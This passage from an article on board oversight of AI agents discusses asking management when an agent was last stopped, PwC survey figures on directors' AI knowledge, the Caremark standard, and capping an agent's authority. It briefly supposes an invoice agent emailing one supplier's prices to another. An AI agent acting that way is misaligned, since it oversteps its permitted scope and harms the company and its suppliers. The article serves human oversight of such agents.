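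Directors can improve almost any question by asking for a date and a result. Management can answer yes to "Can we stop the agent?" without ever having tried. A better question is "When did you last stop it, and how long did that take?", because management needs to have run a drill to give a date and a time. None of the four publications suggests asking whether a worried employee can reach the board without going through management, but the events at OpenAI make that question worth adding.

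### Can directors judge what they don't understand?

In PwC's 2026 survey of directors, 71% said AI was the board capability most in need of strengthening. Only 18% rated the measures they receive linking AI's results, risks and business performance as good or excellent, and 25% said the same of information on AI investments and returns. PwC sells help with both board skills and reporting, and the survey records directors' opinions without testing their knowledge. But the low ratings suggest that poor reports are part of the problem. Even a machine learning expert couldn't judge the invoice agent from a report that left out its permissions.

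Directors who don't understand agents are arguably approving them on trust. For example, they may mistake an instruction for a permission, as project teams do.

The law doesn't expect directors to be experts. The court in *Caremark* quoted Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that "Directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors". Sanatkumar likewise thinks directors need to understand the implications and boundaries of the company's choices, but not every technical detail. Airline boards buy aircraft that few of their members could design, but they can rely on established safety standards and decades of accident records. Boards have far less of either for AI agents.

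How much directors need to understand depends on how much authority they give the agent. A $100,000 cap in the payment system limits the loss even if no director knows what a language model is. But it doesn't stop the agent from emailing one supplier's prices to another, and a director who has never thought of that risk won't notice that the report doesn't mention it.

At least one person without a stake in the project, such as a director with technical experience or an outside adviser, should therefore check the report for omissions. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, according to PwC, so many boards may have to look for such a person. But the other directors may then simply defer to the expert.

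Before the vote, the chair can ask each director to explain how the agent could cost the company the most and what would stop it. If most of them can't, the board should postpone the decision or reduce the agent's authority until they can.
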